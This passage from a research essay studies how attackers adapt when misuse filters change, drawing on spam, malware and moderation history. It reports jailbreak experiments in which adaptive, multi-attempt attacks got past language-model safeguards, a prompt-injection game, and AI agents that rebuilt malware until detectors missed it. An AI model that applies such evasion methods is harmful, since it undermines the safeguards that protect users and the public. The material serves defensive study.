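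The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam in ordinary mail, but it was easier to evade once spammers could test it. A company that compares two versions of a filter only on ordinary traffic could therefore release the one that is easier to evade.

Lowd and Meek found only frequent retraining to be an effective defence. Before retraining, the padded messages reduced the amount of spam the filters blocked by between 63% and 99.9%. After retraining on padded spam, the filters blocked about as much as before the attack. However, the spammers in this test kept using their old word lists. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" a company can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists.

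### Ten attempts instead of one

Those filters date from 2004 and scored individual words. More recent experiments use language models both to attack and to defend. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 300 harmful tasks. The first test used one fixed prompt per task. In the second, an attacking model made up to ten attempts, revising its request after each reply. The layered defence adds safety instructions to every request and has the model reread its answer before releasing it.

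With one fixed prompt, attacks on the layered defence succeeded for 9.7% of tasks on Qwen and 4.0% on Llama. With ten attempts, success rates rose to 45.0% and 11.7%. A fixed test could also hide large differences between defences. On Llama, two simpler defences performed about the same against fixed prompts, letting through 8.0% and 7.0%, but when the attacker could try again, attacks succeeded for 16.3% and 31.3% of tasks.

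To find out whether the replies or the extra attempts made the difference, Bayoumi and colleagues repeated the Qwen test on 100 tasks with the replies hidden. The attacker learned only that each attempt had failed.

| Tasks on which the attack succeeded (of 100) | No defence | Layered defence |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt | 33 | 11 |
| Ten attempts, replies hidden | 70 | 41 |
| Ten attempts, replies visible | 72 | 48 |

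Most of the gain came from trying again, and repetition alone could produce a rise of this size. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 69% of the time. The observed rates were lower, which suggests that some tasks stayed difficult however often the attacker tried. Seeing the replies added 2 tasks in one comparison and 7 in the other. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a sample of 100 could easily miss a moderate benefit.

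Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that making refusals less informative is unlikely to help much. The spam results seem to contradict this, but the spammers sent thousands of queries and compared messages that passed with messages that failed. Bayoumi's attacking model had ten attempts and stopped at its first success, so it had only failures to learn from. The conclusion may hold for a casual attacker who gives up after ten attempts, but the experiment provides little evidence about a group that probes for weeks.

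An earlier version of the layered defence used a classifier to decide which requests needed protection. It labelled 116 of the 300 harmful requests safe, and these accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. Anthropic's two-stage filter also uses a first check to decide which exchanges get a closer look, so loosening that check could matter more than loosening the second.

The final version refused more harmless requests. When Bayoumi and colleagues tested 250 harmless prompts worded to resemble harmful ones, refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Their figures also give a rough idea of how many more attacks would get through if the defence were loosened. On both models, moving from the layered defence to the next most effective one would let through about 1.6 percentage points more attacks for each point of false refusals removed. Removing the weakest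 defence altogether would let through about 12 points more on Qwen and 3 on Llama for each point of false refusals removed, though the Qwen figure is very uncertain because it rests on a difference of three prompts. The first step back from a strict setting may therefore let through far fewer extra attacks per false refusal avoided than the last step, at least when the steps are different defences rather than different thresholds.

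### Filters that learn from attacks

A fixed filter can lose most of its effectiveness against an attacker that adapts. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, put Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, in front of the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The classifier cut the success rate of plain harmful requests from 25.9% to 2.8%. The researchers then tested two attack programs that revise their requests based on the model's answers. The classifier cut one program's success rate from 50.0% to 39.9% and the other's from 98.0% to 97.9%.

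Their own defence learns from its failures. After each conversation, a separate call to the same model judges whether the answer was harmful. If it was, the system writes a general rule and adds it to the instructions for similar future requests. This cut the success rates of the two attack programs to 7.8% and 17.8%. In a run of 100 tasks, the more successful program broke the undefended model 98 times, in a median of 3 rounds, and the defended model 10 times, in a median of 11.5 rounds.

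In a test on another model, GLM-5.2, Le and colleagues froze the defence's rules after the first 100 tasks and let the attacks continue. The attacker succeeded on 23.4% of tasks with no defence, 13.4% with the frozen rules and 9.4% when the system kept learning. The early rules therefore provided about 70% of the benefit, which suggests that these attacks had much in common. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the defence may do worse against attacks unlike those it has already encountered.

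This way of learning works only if some attacks succeed first and the judge notices them. For biological weapons, a company could not responsibly wait for real misses, so it would have to hire attackers to produce the failures. The judge can also mistake legitimate work for harmful work, which lowered the model's score on one set of harmless tasks from 66.9% without the rules to 64.7% with a frozen set and 63.1% when the system kept learning. If a company loosens a filter and then lets it update itself, the filter could gradually become strict again.

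Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, measured how many updates a filter needs to recover from a new kind of attack. Their guard is a small classifier that flags requests unlike its training data and then trains on them one at a time. They exposed it to ten waves of attacks, each using a different known jailbreak. As it trained, they tested it on 50 further attacks from the same wave. It reached its best detection rate after a median of 2 updates (range 2 to 38). Llama Guard, updated the same way, took a median of 4 and at most 44. Jailbreaks that obscured the wording of a request were the hardest to learn. AdaptiveGuard's accuracy on ordinary requests changed by less than half a percentage point.

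Each update took 0.6 seconds, so a company would spend far more time finding the right examples than training on them. Every example used for an update in this experiment was a real attack, but the detector's reported accuracy implies that it also flagged about 3% of familiar requests as unusual. In the first section's invented traffic of a million requests, that rate would produce more than 30,000 false alarms, and someone would have to separate the attacks from them before retraining. Yang and colleagues also kept the attacks the same while the guard learned, so it recovered in two updates against an opponent that did not respond.

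*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studied slower changes, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. A detector was trained on the first month of data, and its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Retraining it every week on its own classifications, without new human labels, reduced the average miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, with false positives held at 0.1%. This worked as well as retraining on correct labels.

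The method works only if attacks change gradually. When Piet and colleagues tried two kinds of automated jailbreak that were absent from the training data, the retrained detector caught 10% and 14% of the attempts that drew harmful answers. A separate monitor, which checks whether a suspicious wording also gets the model to answer other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%. An announcement that sent many attackers to a newly allowed topic at once might cause the same problem. The filter would label the requests it missed as harmless and then train on those labels.

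Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers were unaware of the detector, and reconstructed most of the daily mix of jailbreaks from votes on a website where people shared them. The rising miss rate therefore measures drift in that mix and is not evidence that attackers were responding to the detector. The rate could rise faster if attackers were actively trying to beat the detector.

### What people do with information

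An attack program runs when a researcher starts it, whereas a person may decide to attack after hearing that a filter has been loosened. Experiments with human attackers therefore come closer to showing how attackers respond to such announcements.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed 563,349 attack records from Tensor Trust, an online game played in 2023 and 2024. Each player protects an imaginary bank account with instructions to a language model and tries to talk the models guarding other accounts into granting access. Players can read every attack on their own account and see whether it worked. Of the attacks that succeeded against them, players used 10.0% on someone else within a week. They did the same with 0.7% of the attacks that failed, and with 0.03% of comparable attacks that were circulating but had never reached them. About four-fifths of the reuse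 of successful attacks within two weeks happened on the first day.

Players distinguished real success from apparent success. Some attacks drew a reply that began with "access granted" but failed under the game's rules, and players reused only 1.0% of these. If people who attack AI models behave similarly, a published example that demonstrably works would influence them more than a claim that a filter blocks less. Defenders also learned. Of those who returned within a week of a break-in, 78% changed their defence, and the success rate of similar attacks against them then fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other players.

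Most of the reuse came from people who were already attacking. The payoff example in the previous section suggested that announcements would instead matter most to occasional attackers. The game can't show whether that is true, because it permitted and rewarded attacks, and players received a working attack rather than news about a filter. Chen and colleagues also observed what players received instead of assigning it at random. They propose testing whether security tools should describe an attack to its target without giving the full text.

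Researchers have randomised what attackers are told about decoys, which are fake computers placed on a network to waste an intruder's time. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed a day-long exercise with 123 professional red-teamers, people hired to attack systems to test them. The organisers assigned each person at random to a network with or without decoys, and either told them that deception might be present or said nothing. Decoys affected the attackers most when the organisers had told them deception was possible. According to *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021), participants who believed deception was present were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt.

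A warning about decoys can affect AI attackers. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI agent searched software for vulnerabilities. The agent found fewer real vulnerabilities when it was told that the code might contain decoys, even when there were none, apparently because it treated genuine flaws as possible decoys.

All these notices warned of extra protection. News of weaker protection need not have an equal and opposite effect, because a warning can slow down someone who is already attacking, while news of a loosening has to lead someone to start, continue or change targets. No published experiment seems to have compared attackers who were told that a filter had been loosened with attackers who did not know.

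### The missing experiment

A company could run such an experiment with hired red-teamers before releasing an update. All of them would spend the first week attacking the old filter, to measure how active and skilled each person was. The company would then loosen the filter for everyone but tell only a randomly chosen half of the group, using the wording of its planned announcement. The participants would work separately and agree not to share information. Both halves would face the same filter, so any systematic difference between them in attempts, topics or successes would come from the announcement.

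Participants need a reason to stop attacking. Ordinary red-teaming does not give them one, because people paid to attack will do so whatever they hear about the filter. The company could instead give each participant a budget, charge for every attempt, pay for successes, and offer other paid work that they could switch to at any time. They would then face roughly the choice described in the payoff example. For the test, the filter could treat harmless topics as forbidden, so that a successful attack would not release anything dangerous.

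A larger version would borrow the design of the decoy study and vary the filter as well:

| | Told nothing | Told that the filter may have been loosened |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter | Normal behaviour | Response to the news alone |
| New filter | Response to what probing reveals | Response to the news and the change together |

The word "may" keeps the message true for everyone who receives it. The group that gets the news but keeps the old filter would show whether an announcement attracts attempts even when misuse has not become easier. The company could also reuse the requests recorded under the old filter to measure the change effect.

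The analysis should separate the number of attempts from their success rate. Suppose that 100 people who don't know the filter was loosened make 1,000 attempts and succeed in 2% of them, while 100 who do know make 1,500 and succeed in 3%. The second group has 45 successes and the first has 20. At a 2% success rate, 1,500 attempts would have produced 30 successes, so the other 15 come from better-aimed requests. Request limits might address the extra attempts, whereas better aim would be a reason to say less publicly about which topics changed.

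Finding enough people would be difficult. If 20% of the uninformed group succeeded at least once, detecting a rise to 30% with the usual 80% probability would take about 290 people in each group. A study the size of the decoy exercise, split in half, could reliably detect only a rise to about 43%. Counting attempts instead of people would help less than one might expect, because one person's attempts tend to be similar. Smaller effects on skilled attackers may still be measurable. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025), another controlled experiment with human attackers, found that psychological manipulation reduced how far they got into a network, though the result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.0495).

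Researchers could use AI agents to run large samples cheaply and compare announcements with different levels of detail. But the results would depend on the goals and costs they wrote into the agents' instructions. Neither version of the experiment could show how many new attackers an announcement attracts or how many come from another provider, because the experimenters choose the participants.

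## How spammers and malware authors test and outlast detectors

Spammers and malware authors have worked against changing filters for more than twenty years. They decide whether to attack, what to try and when to give up, so their behaviour can show whether a filter change draws in new attackers or moves existing ones elsewhere. An experiment with recruited attackers cannot show this. However, most of the recorded changes made filters stricter, so they are better evidence of how attackers respond when a method stops working than when one starts working again.

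### What drift means

Engineers measure a filter's accuracy on traffic from one period and then use the filter on traffic from a later one. Drift is any difference between the two. If x is a request and y is its true label, harmful or harmless, then the traffic in a period has the distribution

P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x | y).

The share of each label in the traffic, P(y), can change, and so can what the requests with each label look like, P(x | y).

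*"In vivo" spam filtering* (Fawcett, 2003) shows how much the share of email that is spam can vary. When Fawcett combined a 2002 spam archive with his own legitimate mail, the weekly share ranged from 67% to 99%. In another person's mailbox, the daily share ranged from 32% to 90% within a month. If only this share changes, a filter still misses the same percentage of spam, but the number of misses changes, and so does the proportion of blocked messages that are spam.

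The content of spam also changes, often for reasons unrelated to filters. In one week of 2002, words such as "nigeria" and "beneficiary" surged as spammers sent fraudulent offers to share a bank fortune. In April 2003, sellers of playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men flooded mailboxes, but soon afterwards few of the words specific to that campaign were useful for spotting spam. Harmless content can change too. After news of an outbreak, for example, a biology filter would receive many innocent questions about a pathogen that users had rarely mentioned before.

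Finally, attackers change their tactics because of the filter. Once filters checked for telltale words, spammers disguised them. When filters could undo the disguises, spammers padded their messages with ordinary words.

A new fashion and a new evasion tactic both change P(x | harmful), the distribution of harmful requests, so analysts may not be able to tell them apart from the traffic alone. Evasion is the more likely explanation if the change closely follows a filter update, affects the features that the filter uses, and does not appear where a different filter is in use. When a company loosens or tightens its rule about what is forbidden, it changes P(y | x), because the same request now has a different label. Analysts should keep this separate from drift in the traffic.

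The distinction matters for the new filter in the first section's invented example, which missed 3% of harmful requests, or 3 of the 100 in each million requests. If the number of harmful requests doubles, the filter misses 6, although it works as well as before. If the number stays at 100 but half of the attackers adopt a disguise that gets past the filter 21% of the time, it misses about 12. Adding investigators might be enough in the first case, but the second calls for retraining the filter.

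### Which spam tricks died out

The best long-run evidence on spammers' tactics comes from SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter. It runs hundreds of tests on each message and marks the message as spam if the combined score exceeds a threshold. Most of the tests look for a particular trick, so researchers can run them on old mail to see how common each trick was at different times.

Pu and Webb did this in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006). Irwin and Friedman repeated the study in *Spam Construction Trends* (2008) with 169,274 spam messages from 2003 to 2007. The table shows how many tricks followed each pattern.

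| Pattern | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Died out | 236 (48%) | 316 (51%) |
| Persisted | 64 (13%) | 197 (31%) |
| Mixed or erratic | 195 (39%) | 111 (18%) |

In both studies, about half of the tricks died out, but the share that persisted was more than twice as large in the replication. Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own. They also counted a trick as extinct if it had been almost absent throughout, so some of the "extinct" tricks had never been popular. One half is therefore only a rough estimate.

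In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Guerra, Guedes and colleagues compared changes to the SpamAssassin filter with changes in spammers' tricks. They ran six releases of the filter, dated from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages collected between 1998 and 2010. For every release except the latest, the newly added tests matched fewer tricks per message in the years after the release. The 2007 release recognised more than 65% of the spam from 2006, the best result of the six, but less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

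Guerra and colleagues conclude that spammers notice when a filter detects a tactic and then use it less. The timing fits, but part of the decline might have happened anyway. Developers write tests for tricks that are common at the time, and a trick at its most popular is likely to become less common even if spammers ignore the filter. In one of the paper's examples, spammers' use of web-page code to disguise words declined from the end of 2003, but SpamAssassin first included tests for this trick in its June 2004 release. That release cannot have started the decline, although other filters may have caused it.

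Some spam tricks became rarer after SpamAssassin began testing for them, but others did not. Malformed message identifiers imitating Microsoft Outlook appeared in 23% of spam before the test and 1% afterwards. Subject lines in capitals fell from 13% to 1%, while subject lines containing illegal characters rose from 1% to 5%. A spammer has little reason to abandon a detected trick if it still helps against other filters, or if it adds too little to a message's spam score to get it blocked.

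Many spammers also failed to keep up. In 2010, the newest release was the best at recognising about 60% of spam, and older releases did better on the rest, probably because some senders still used old software or believed that old tricks worked. According to Guerra and colleagues, Sullivan (2004) found that most of the variation among 2,500 spam messages was unrelated to their date, and concluded that spam evolves slowly. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2013) examined 5.1 million messages and described spam as continually changing. Both descriptions can be true if some spammers invent new tricks while many others keep sending much the same messages.

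### Old tricks that may have come back

SpamAssassin's developers also removed tests they no longer considered useful. The 2009 release dropped 253 of the previous release's 636 tests and added 92. Because the code is public, any spammer could see exactly which tests were gone, which is more detail than an AI company would give about a loosened filter.

In 2010, the share of spam that the 2007 release recognised best rose again. Guerra and colleagues suggest that spammers may have realised that the newer release was worse at detecting an old tactic and gone back to it. This would be a direct example of attackers exploiting a loosened filter, but the evidence is weak. The collection ends in February 2010, so the rise is based on only two months of mail, and the researchers did not check whether the returning messages used the tricks whose tests had been dropped.

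Guerra and colleagues found another possible case in a group of messages that was common before 2002. None of the six releases caught more than a third of these messages. The researchers think an earlier filter had probably almost eliminated this kind of spam, and the developers then stopped testing for it. Such spam was increasing slightly in the last years of the study. A filter updated to catch the newest attacks may therefore let old ones through again, so the researchers propose combining old and new filters.

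An AI company could make the same mistake when it looks for rules to relax. A rule that rarely blocks anything harmful may be unnecessary, or it may be deterring attackers from trying, and the company's traffic will look the same in both cases.

### How Facebook tried to slow attackers down

Email filters of that period often took months to change. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes a much faster contest between attackers and defenders. In March 2011, Facebook's defences checked user actions 25 billion times a day.

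Stein and colleagues divide the contest into four phases. In the attack phase, no one has noticed the attack. In the detect phase, the company knows about the attack but is still preparing its response. In the defence phase, the response works and the attackers have not yet noticed. In the mutate phase, they have noticed and are looking for a way around the response. The attack does damage in the first two phases, so the company tries to shorten those and lengthen the other two.

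Speed can matter more than accuracy. Stein and colleagues would rather have a response with a 2% false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than one with a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. In one phishing attack, the system detected the problem in the eighth hour, responded immediately, and improved the response during the attack.

Facebook tried to lengthen the defence phase by hiding its response. Someone suspected of sending phishing messages could still see those messages in their own account, but the intended victims could not. Attackers who checked their own test accounts would therefore wrongly believe the attack was working. The company tried to lengthen the mutate phase by basing its decisions on things that are hard to change. Attackers can easily reword a message, but they need networks of hijacked computers to keep changing the internet addresses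 they send from. Many attackers did acquire such networks, so this made attacks harder but didn't stop them.

An AI company would find it harder than Facebook did to hide a block. Facebook could deceive the sender because the message was meant for someone else. An AI model's answer goes back to the person who asked, so the company can hide a block only by giving a deliberately poor answer, as with Anthropic's short-lived hidden safeguard. Honest users who trigger the filter by mistake get that poor answer too.

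Announcing a loosening does the opposite of what Facebook did, because attackers whose methods have stopped working learn from the announcement when it is worth trying again. Facebook had much less reason than an AI company to announce its changes, since few honest users had given up doing something useful because of a spam filter.

### Black-market prices as a gauge

Facebook could count only the attacks it detected, but market prices can reveal a weakness in a defence even when the company cannot see the attacks that get through. In *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues (2014) studied the black market in phone-verified Google accounts. The phone check made these accounts 10 to 100 times as expensive as unverified ones. The researchers tracked the advertised prices of 14 sellers and bought 2,217 accounts from seven of them, at $85 to $500 per thousand.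 All of the accounts worked on delivery, but Google had disabled 68% of them within a month.

Account prices fell by 30 to 40% during the study. Sellers had found nearly free telephone numbers through internet calling services. Solving one CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, could yield 25 accounts. Between October and January, accounts verified with these numbers made up 60 to 80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled for abuse. In January, Google blocked these numbers and limited other suspect numbers to one account each. Prices then returned to their earlier level.

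The price fell when a cheap source of numbers appeared and rose when Google blocked it, so the most likely explanation is a change in the sellers' costs. Weak demand or more competition among sellers could also lower the price.

Sellers were still in business in April, when the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts. The phone company behind 80% of the earlier accounts was behind only 12% of these, and some sellers were using internet calling services that the researchers had not seen before. Google's action pushed sellers to other sources of phone numbers, but it still made accounts more expensive.

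Loosening an AI misuse filter should make workarounds cheaper to supply, which would lower the price of any that are sold. Announcing the change might also attract more buyers, which would raise the price. These effects could cancel out, so a stable price would not prove that nothing had changed. Investigators would also need to estimate how many workarounds were being sold.

### Testing malware in private

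Malware authors can test their product on the defender's detectors before anyone sees it, which spammers and account sellers usually can't do. Public scanning services such as VirusTotal check an uploaded file against the detectors of more than 70 security companies. However, VirusTotal also shares information about newly uploaded files, so an author who uses it risks exposing the malware. Criminals therefore run private "counter-antivirus" services that give similar results without alerting the companies.

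One of these was AVCheck. TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware* notes that customers could try a file against several antivirus engines without raising alarms. AVCheck was one of the most widely used services of its kind in the world, according to a Dutch police statement relayed in INCIBE's *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*. On May 27, 2025, US authorities, working with the Netherlands and Finland, seized four internet domains and a server belonging to AVCheck and related services (The Hacker News, 2025). France, Germany, Denmark, Portugal and Ukraine also took part in the wider operation. The related services offered "crypting", which uses software to make malware harder for antivirus programs to detect, so a customer could disguise a file with one service and check the result with another.

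In the query models described earlier, each trial uses some of the attacker's resources and may reveal the attack. A private scanner removes most of that risk. Its customers don't need an announcement that a detector has changed, because they can rescan a file after every update and see whether a product has started or stopped detecting it. Closing such a service makes testing harder until its customers find another.

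AI companies can observe attackers' tests more easily than antivirus companies can. An antivirus program runs on customers' computers, so criminals can get a copy and test against it in private. A commercial misuse filter runs on the provider's servers, so anyone who probes it has to send requests that the provider can record. Spreading those requests over many accounts doesn't keep them out of the logs. Attackers could practise in private only if the filter leaked or a freely available filter made similar mistakes.

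### Verdicts that change while the file stays the same

Detectors can also change their verdicts when attackers have done nothing. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) tracked daily scans by 65 antivirus engines of 14,423 files that users had just sent to VirusTotal for the first time. Over more than a year, the engines changed their verdicts 2.57 million times, even though the files stayed the same. Only 9% of the files received the same verdict from every engine throughout.

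In 67% of these changes, the engine had been updated since the previous scan. In about 15%, the engine's recorded version and update date were the same on both days, so the researchers could not explain the change. Another 3% probably came from updates that had reached some of VirusTotal's computers before others. For the remaining 15%, the version information was missing. More than two-thirds of all the changes came from verdicts that flipped and then flipped back the next day.

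These fluctuations are a nuisance for attackers as well as researchers. A malware author whose file passes after weeks of being blocked may have found a lasting gap, or may find the file blocked again tomorrow. A company comparing two versions of a misuse filter has a similar problem if the filter's verdicts vary between runs. It should run the old version twice on the same requests and count the verdicts that change. A difference between the old and new versions is meaningful only if it is larger than that count.

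Combining several engines made the overall verdict much steadier. When one malicious verdict was enough to label a file malicious, 42% of the files changed status during the year, compared with 3% when two were required. But a stable verdict can still be wrong. Zhu and colleagues found groups of engines whose verdicts were almost identical, so agreement within a group added little evidence. Some engines, including a few with good reputations, also flagged harmless programs simply because the researchers had obfuscated them, much as a biology filter can flag harmless text because it contains alarming keywords.

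### How a random test hides decay

Researchers often test a detector by shuffling all their examples and setting some aside. The test items then come from the same period as the training data, so the results show little about how the detector will perform on items created later. The problem is worse for malware because it comes in families of closely related programs. If the training set includes one member of a family, the detector can easily recognise the others in the test.

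In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how much difference this makes. They used two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, and 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. For the realistic test, they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

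| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| In order of time, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| In order of time, 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Ordering the apps by time cut DREBIN's score by about a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half. The apps in the last row were also ordered by time, but malware made up 90% of both the training and the test sets. With so few harmless apps to flag by mistake, both detectors appeared excellent. A company that tests a misuse filter mostly on harmful requests would get a similarly misleading result. The new filter in the first section's example catches 97% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 3% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half harmful, 97% of its blocks would be correct, compared with only 0.3% in the example's live traffic.

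Pendlebury and colleagues propose three conditions for a fair test of a malware detector. Every training app must be older than every test app. The harmless and harmful apps must come from the same period, or the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones. The share of malware in the test must match the share in real use.

They also propose a measure of how well a detector holds up, called area under time. If f(k) is the detector's score in month k of N, the measure is

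AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ ½[f(k) + f(k+1)],

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months has an AUT of 0.7. One that scores 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7 has an AUT of 0.75, so it is the better choice if the company cannot retrain, even though it starts out worse. Something similar happened in the Android tests. A deep-learning detector had the highest AUT over two years (0.64), although DREBIN beat it in the first few months. MaMaDroid had the highest originally published score of the three and the lowest AUT.

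Retraining helps, but *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the work, found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time. Piet and colleagues had a more encouraging result with their jailbreak detector, which stayed accurate with weekly retraining as long as attacks changed gradually.

The decline in these scores reflects every kind of drift, including changes to Android itself and to harmless apps between 2014 and 2016. The researchers did not measure how much of the decline came from malware authors trying to avoid these detectors, so their figures can't be used to estimate how fast attackers adapt.

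### An espionage group that automated its response

Malware authors used to need time and skilled staff to rebuild their tools after security products began detecting them. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes a group that used AI agents for much of this work. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and says its findings are consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage operation. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations the group had targeted or scouted, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

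The group's agents monitored whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until it passed, then prepared it for use. People mainly chose targets and adjusted the agents' instructions. In Stein and colleagues' terms, automation shortened the defence phase, because the agents quickly noticed a detection, and the mutate phase, because they started on a replacement at once.

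Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, who could previously slow an attacker down by releasing a new detection. It says capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders can develop them. The account does not compare how quickly the group rebuilt with how quickly security companies responded, so it does not show how often attackers are faster. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, and most misuse is less sophisticated.

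The group was evading antivirus products, which are different from a filter on an AI model. But an attacker who can automate one kind of testing can probably automate another, and Anthropic says that persistent attackers "continuously test our safeguards". An announcement that a filter has been loosened would save such a group at most the time until its next round of tests. This supports the earlier theoretical argument that announcements matter most to people who do not routinely test filters.

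### How far the analogy goes

The analogy with spam and malware is closest for ordinary cybercrime. Criminals who use AI models for fraud or data theft make many attempts, expect to profit, and soon learn whether an attack worked. Like spammers, they also use stolen resources. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters who stole a victim's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Charging for blocked requests would not have deterred them, because the bill would have gone to someone else.

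The analogy is much weaker for biological weapons and other catastrophic misuse, mainly because of the number of attempts. A spammer can send a million messages and count how many arrive. Someone seeking dangerous biological knowledge may make only a few requests, and may not learn whether the answers were right until much later, if at all. With so few results to learn from, they have less chance to adapt to a filter, and an announcement that the filter has been loosened might be more useful to them than to a spammer.

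The defender learns slowly for the same reason. In the first section's example, loosening the filter raised the expected misses from 1 to 3 among 100 harmful requests. Even if the company could find every miss, there is about a one-in-five chance that random variation would leave it with no more than one after the loosening. For a spam filter that receives 100,000 spam messages a day, the same change would raise misses from about 1,000 to about 3,000 a day, and its operators would notice at once.

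Labels are also harder for an AI company to obtain. Stein and colleagues count users' spam reports as one of Facebook's two main advantages over attackers, along with its view of activity across the whole site. An AI company can also see activity across its service, but it can't rely on users to report misuse, because the person who receives the answer is the one who asked for it, and an attacker will not report a successful attack. Experts have to judge suspicious requests instead, and they may disagree about dual-use ones.

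The relative harm of missed and wrongly blocked messages is nearly reversed between spam filters and biology filters. Fawcett pointed out that a missed spam message merely irritates someone, while a wrongly deleted email can do serious harm. Spam filters are therefore set to let doubtful messages through, and their developers can wait before responding to new kinds of spam. Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin's developers mainly wrote tests for kinds of spam that made up at least a tenth of the total. Developers of a biology filter can't wait for an attack to become common before they work out how to stop it.

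Profit also matters less. Facebook aimed to defeat attacks by making them unprofitable, which works on people who attack for money. Someone who wants to cause mass harm may continue at a loss, and there may be no market prices that would reveal a weakness.

Finally, a spammer needs many successes, whereas a catastrophe might take only one. If a spam filter's miss rate triples from 1% to 3%, three times as much spam gets through. Across 100 independent attempts at catastrophic misuse, the same change raises the chance of at least one miss from 63% to 95%. This calculation overstates the danger if an attacker needs several correct answers as well as materials and laboratory skill. Even so, a low average miss rate, which would be good evidence for a spam filter, is not enough to show that loosening a misuse filter was safe.

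## Natural experiments: what followed announced changes in protection

Companies outside AI have announced changes in their protections, reversed them, or let the public expect changes that had not yet happened. These episodes are natural experiments, events that no researcher arranged but that let us compare behaviour before and after. The ideal case for measuring the effect of an announcement would be one where there was news of a loosening but the protection itself did not change. The table sorts several episodes by those two conditions.

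| Episode | Did the protection change? | Did the public know? |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, the days around October 27, 2022 | Written rules stayed the same; staff enforcement dropped | People expected looser rules; few knew about the drop in enforcement |
| Meta, from January 7, 2025 | Yes, it became looser | Yes |
| Office macros, February to April 2022 | Not yet | Yes, Microsoft had announced a block |
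| Office macros, April to early July 2022 | Yes, it became stricter | Yes |
| Office macros, July 2022 | Yes, it became looser for about two weeks | Not until users noticed |
| Software flaw published without a patch | No | Yes |
| Software flaw published with a patch | Yes, for users who install the patch | Yes |

Twitter's first days under its new owner and the unpatched software flaws come closest to the ideal, though neither is a perfect match.

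### Slurs on Twitter after the 2022 takeover

Elon Musk, who had said he wanted looser moderation, completed his purchase of Twitter (now X) on October 27, 2022. Within 12 hours, use of an anti-Black slur rose by 500%, according to the Network Contagion Research Institute, which tracks disinformation. *Anti-Black racial slur on Twitter was 3x higher than the 2022 average* (Klepper, 2022) reports this figure and adds that some users seemed to be testing the limits under the new owner. An anonymous user quoted in IBTimes UK's *'N-word' usage on Twitter spikes 500% after Musk's takeover* thanked Musk for the freedom to express racial hatred. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (Barrie, 2022) cites a message from the institute about 4chan forum posts that urged people to spread slurs.

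Enforcement weakened during Twitter's change of ownership, although Musk tweeted that he had not changed any moderation policies. Twitter froze its software and cut access to its internal tools from hundreds of people to about 15, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Time. Most safety staff could then act only against violations likely to cause real-world harm, but automatic enforcement and outside contractors continued to work. The safety team lacked access on the Friday and Saturday after the purchase, when use of one racist slur rose 1,700%, reaching 215 posts every five minutes. Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of safety, called the restriction a normal precaution and wrote in a tweet quoted by Gizmodo, "We're still enforcing our rules at scale."

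The first people to post slurs were responding to the change of owner and what they expected from him, not to news of the restriction, which the press reported only the following week. The first hours therefore show something close to a pure announcement effect, even though Twitter had announced no new rule. The weekend is harder to interpret because users could by then see that offensive posts were staying up.

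Hateful posts on Twitter began to increase just before Musk bought the company, according to *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025), which sampled English-language posts from January 2022 to June 2023. Musk did not yet control the company, so neither the restricted tools nor the later layoffs can explain the start of the increase. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users may have expected Twitter to tolerate such posts. But political arguments may also have contributed, because the US midterm elections were less than two weeks away when the sale closed.

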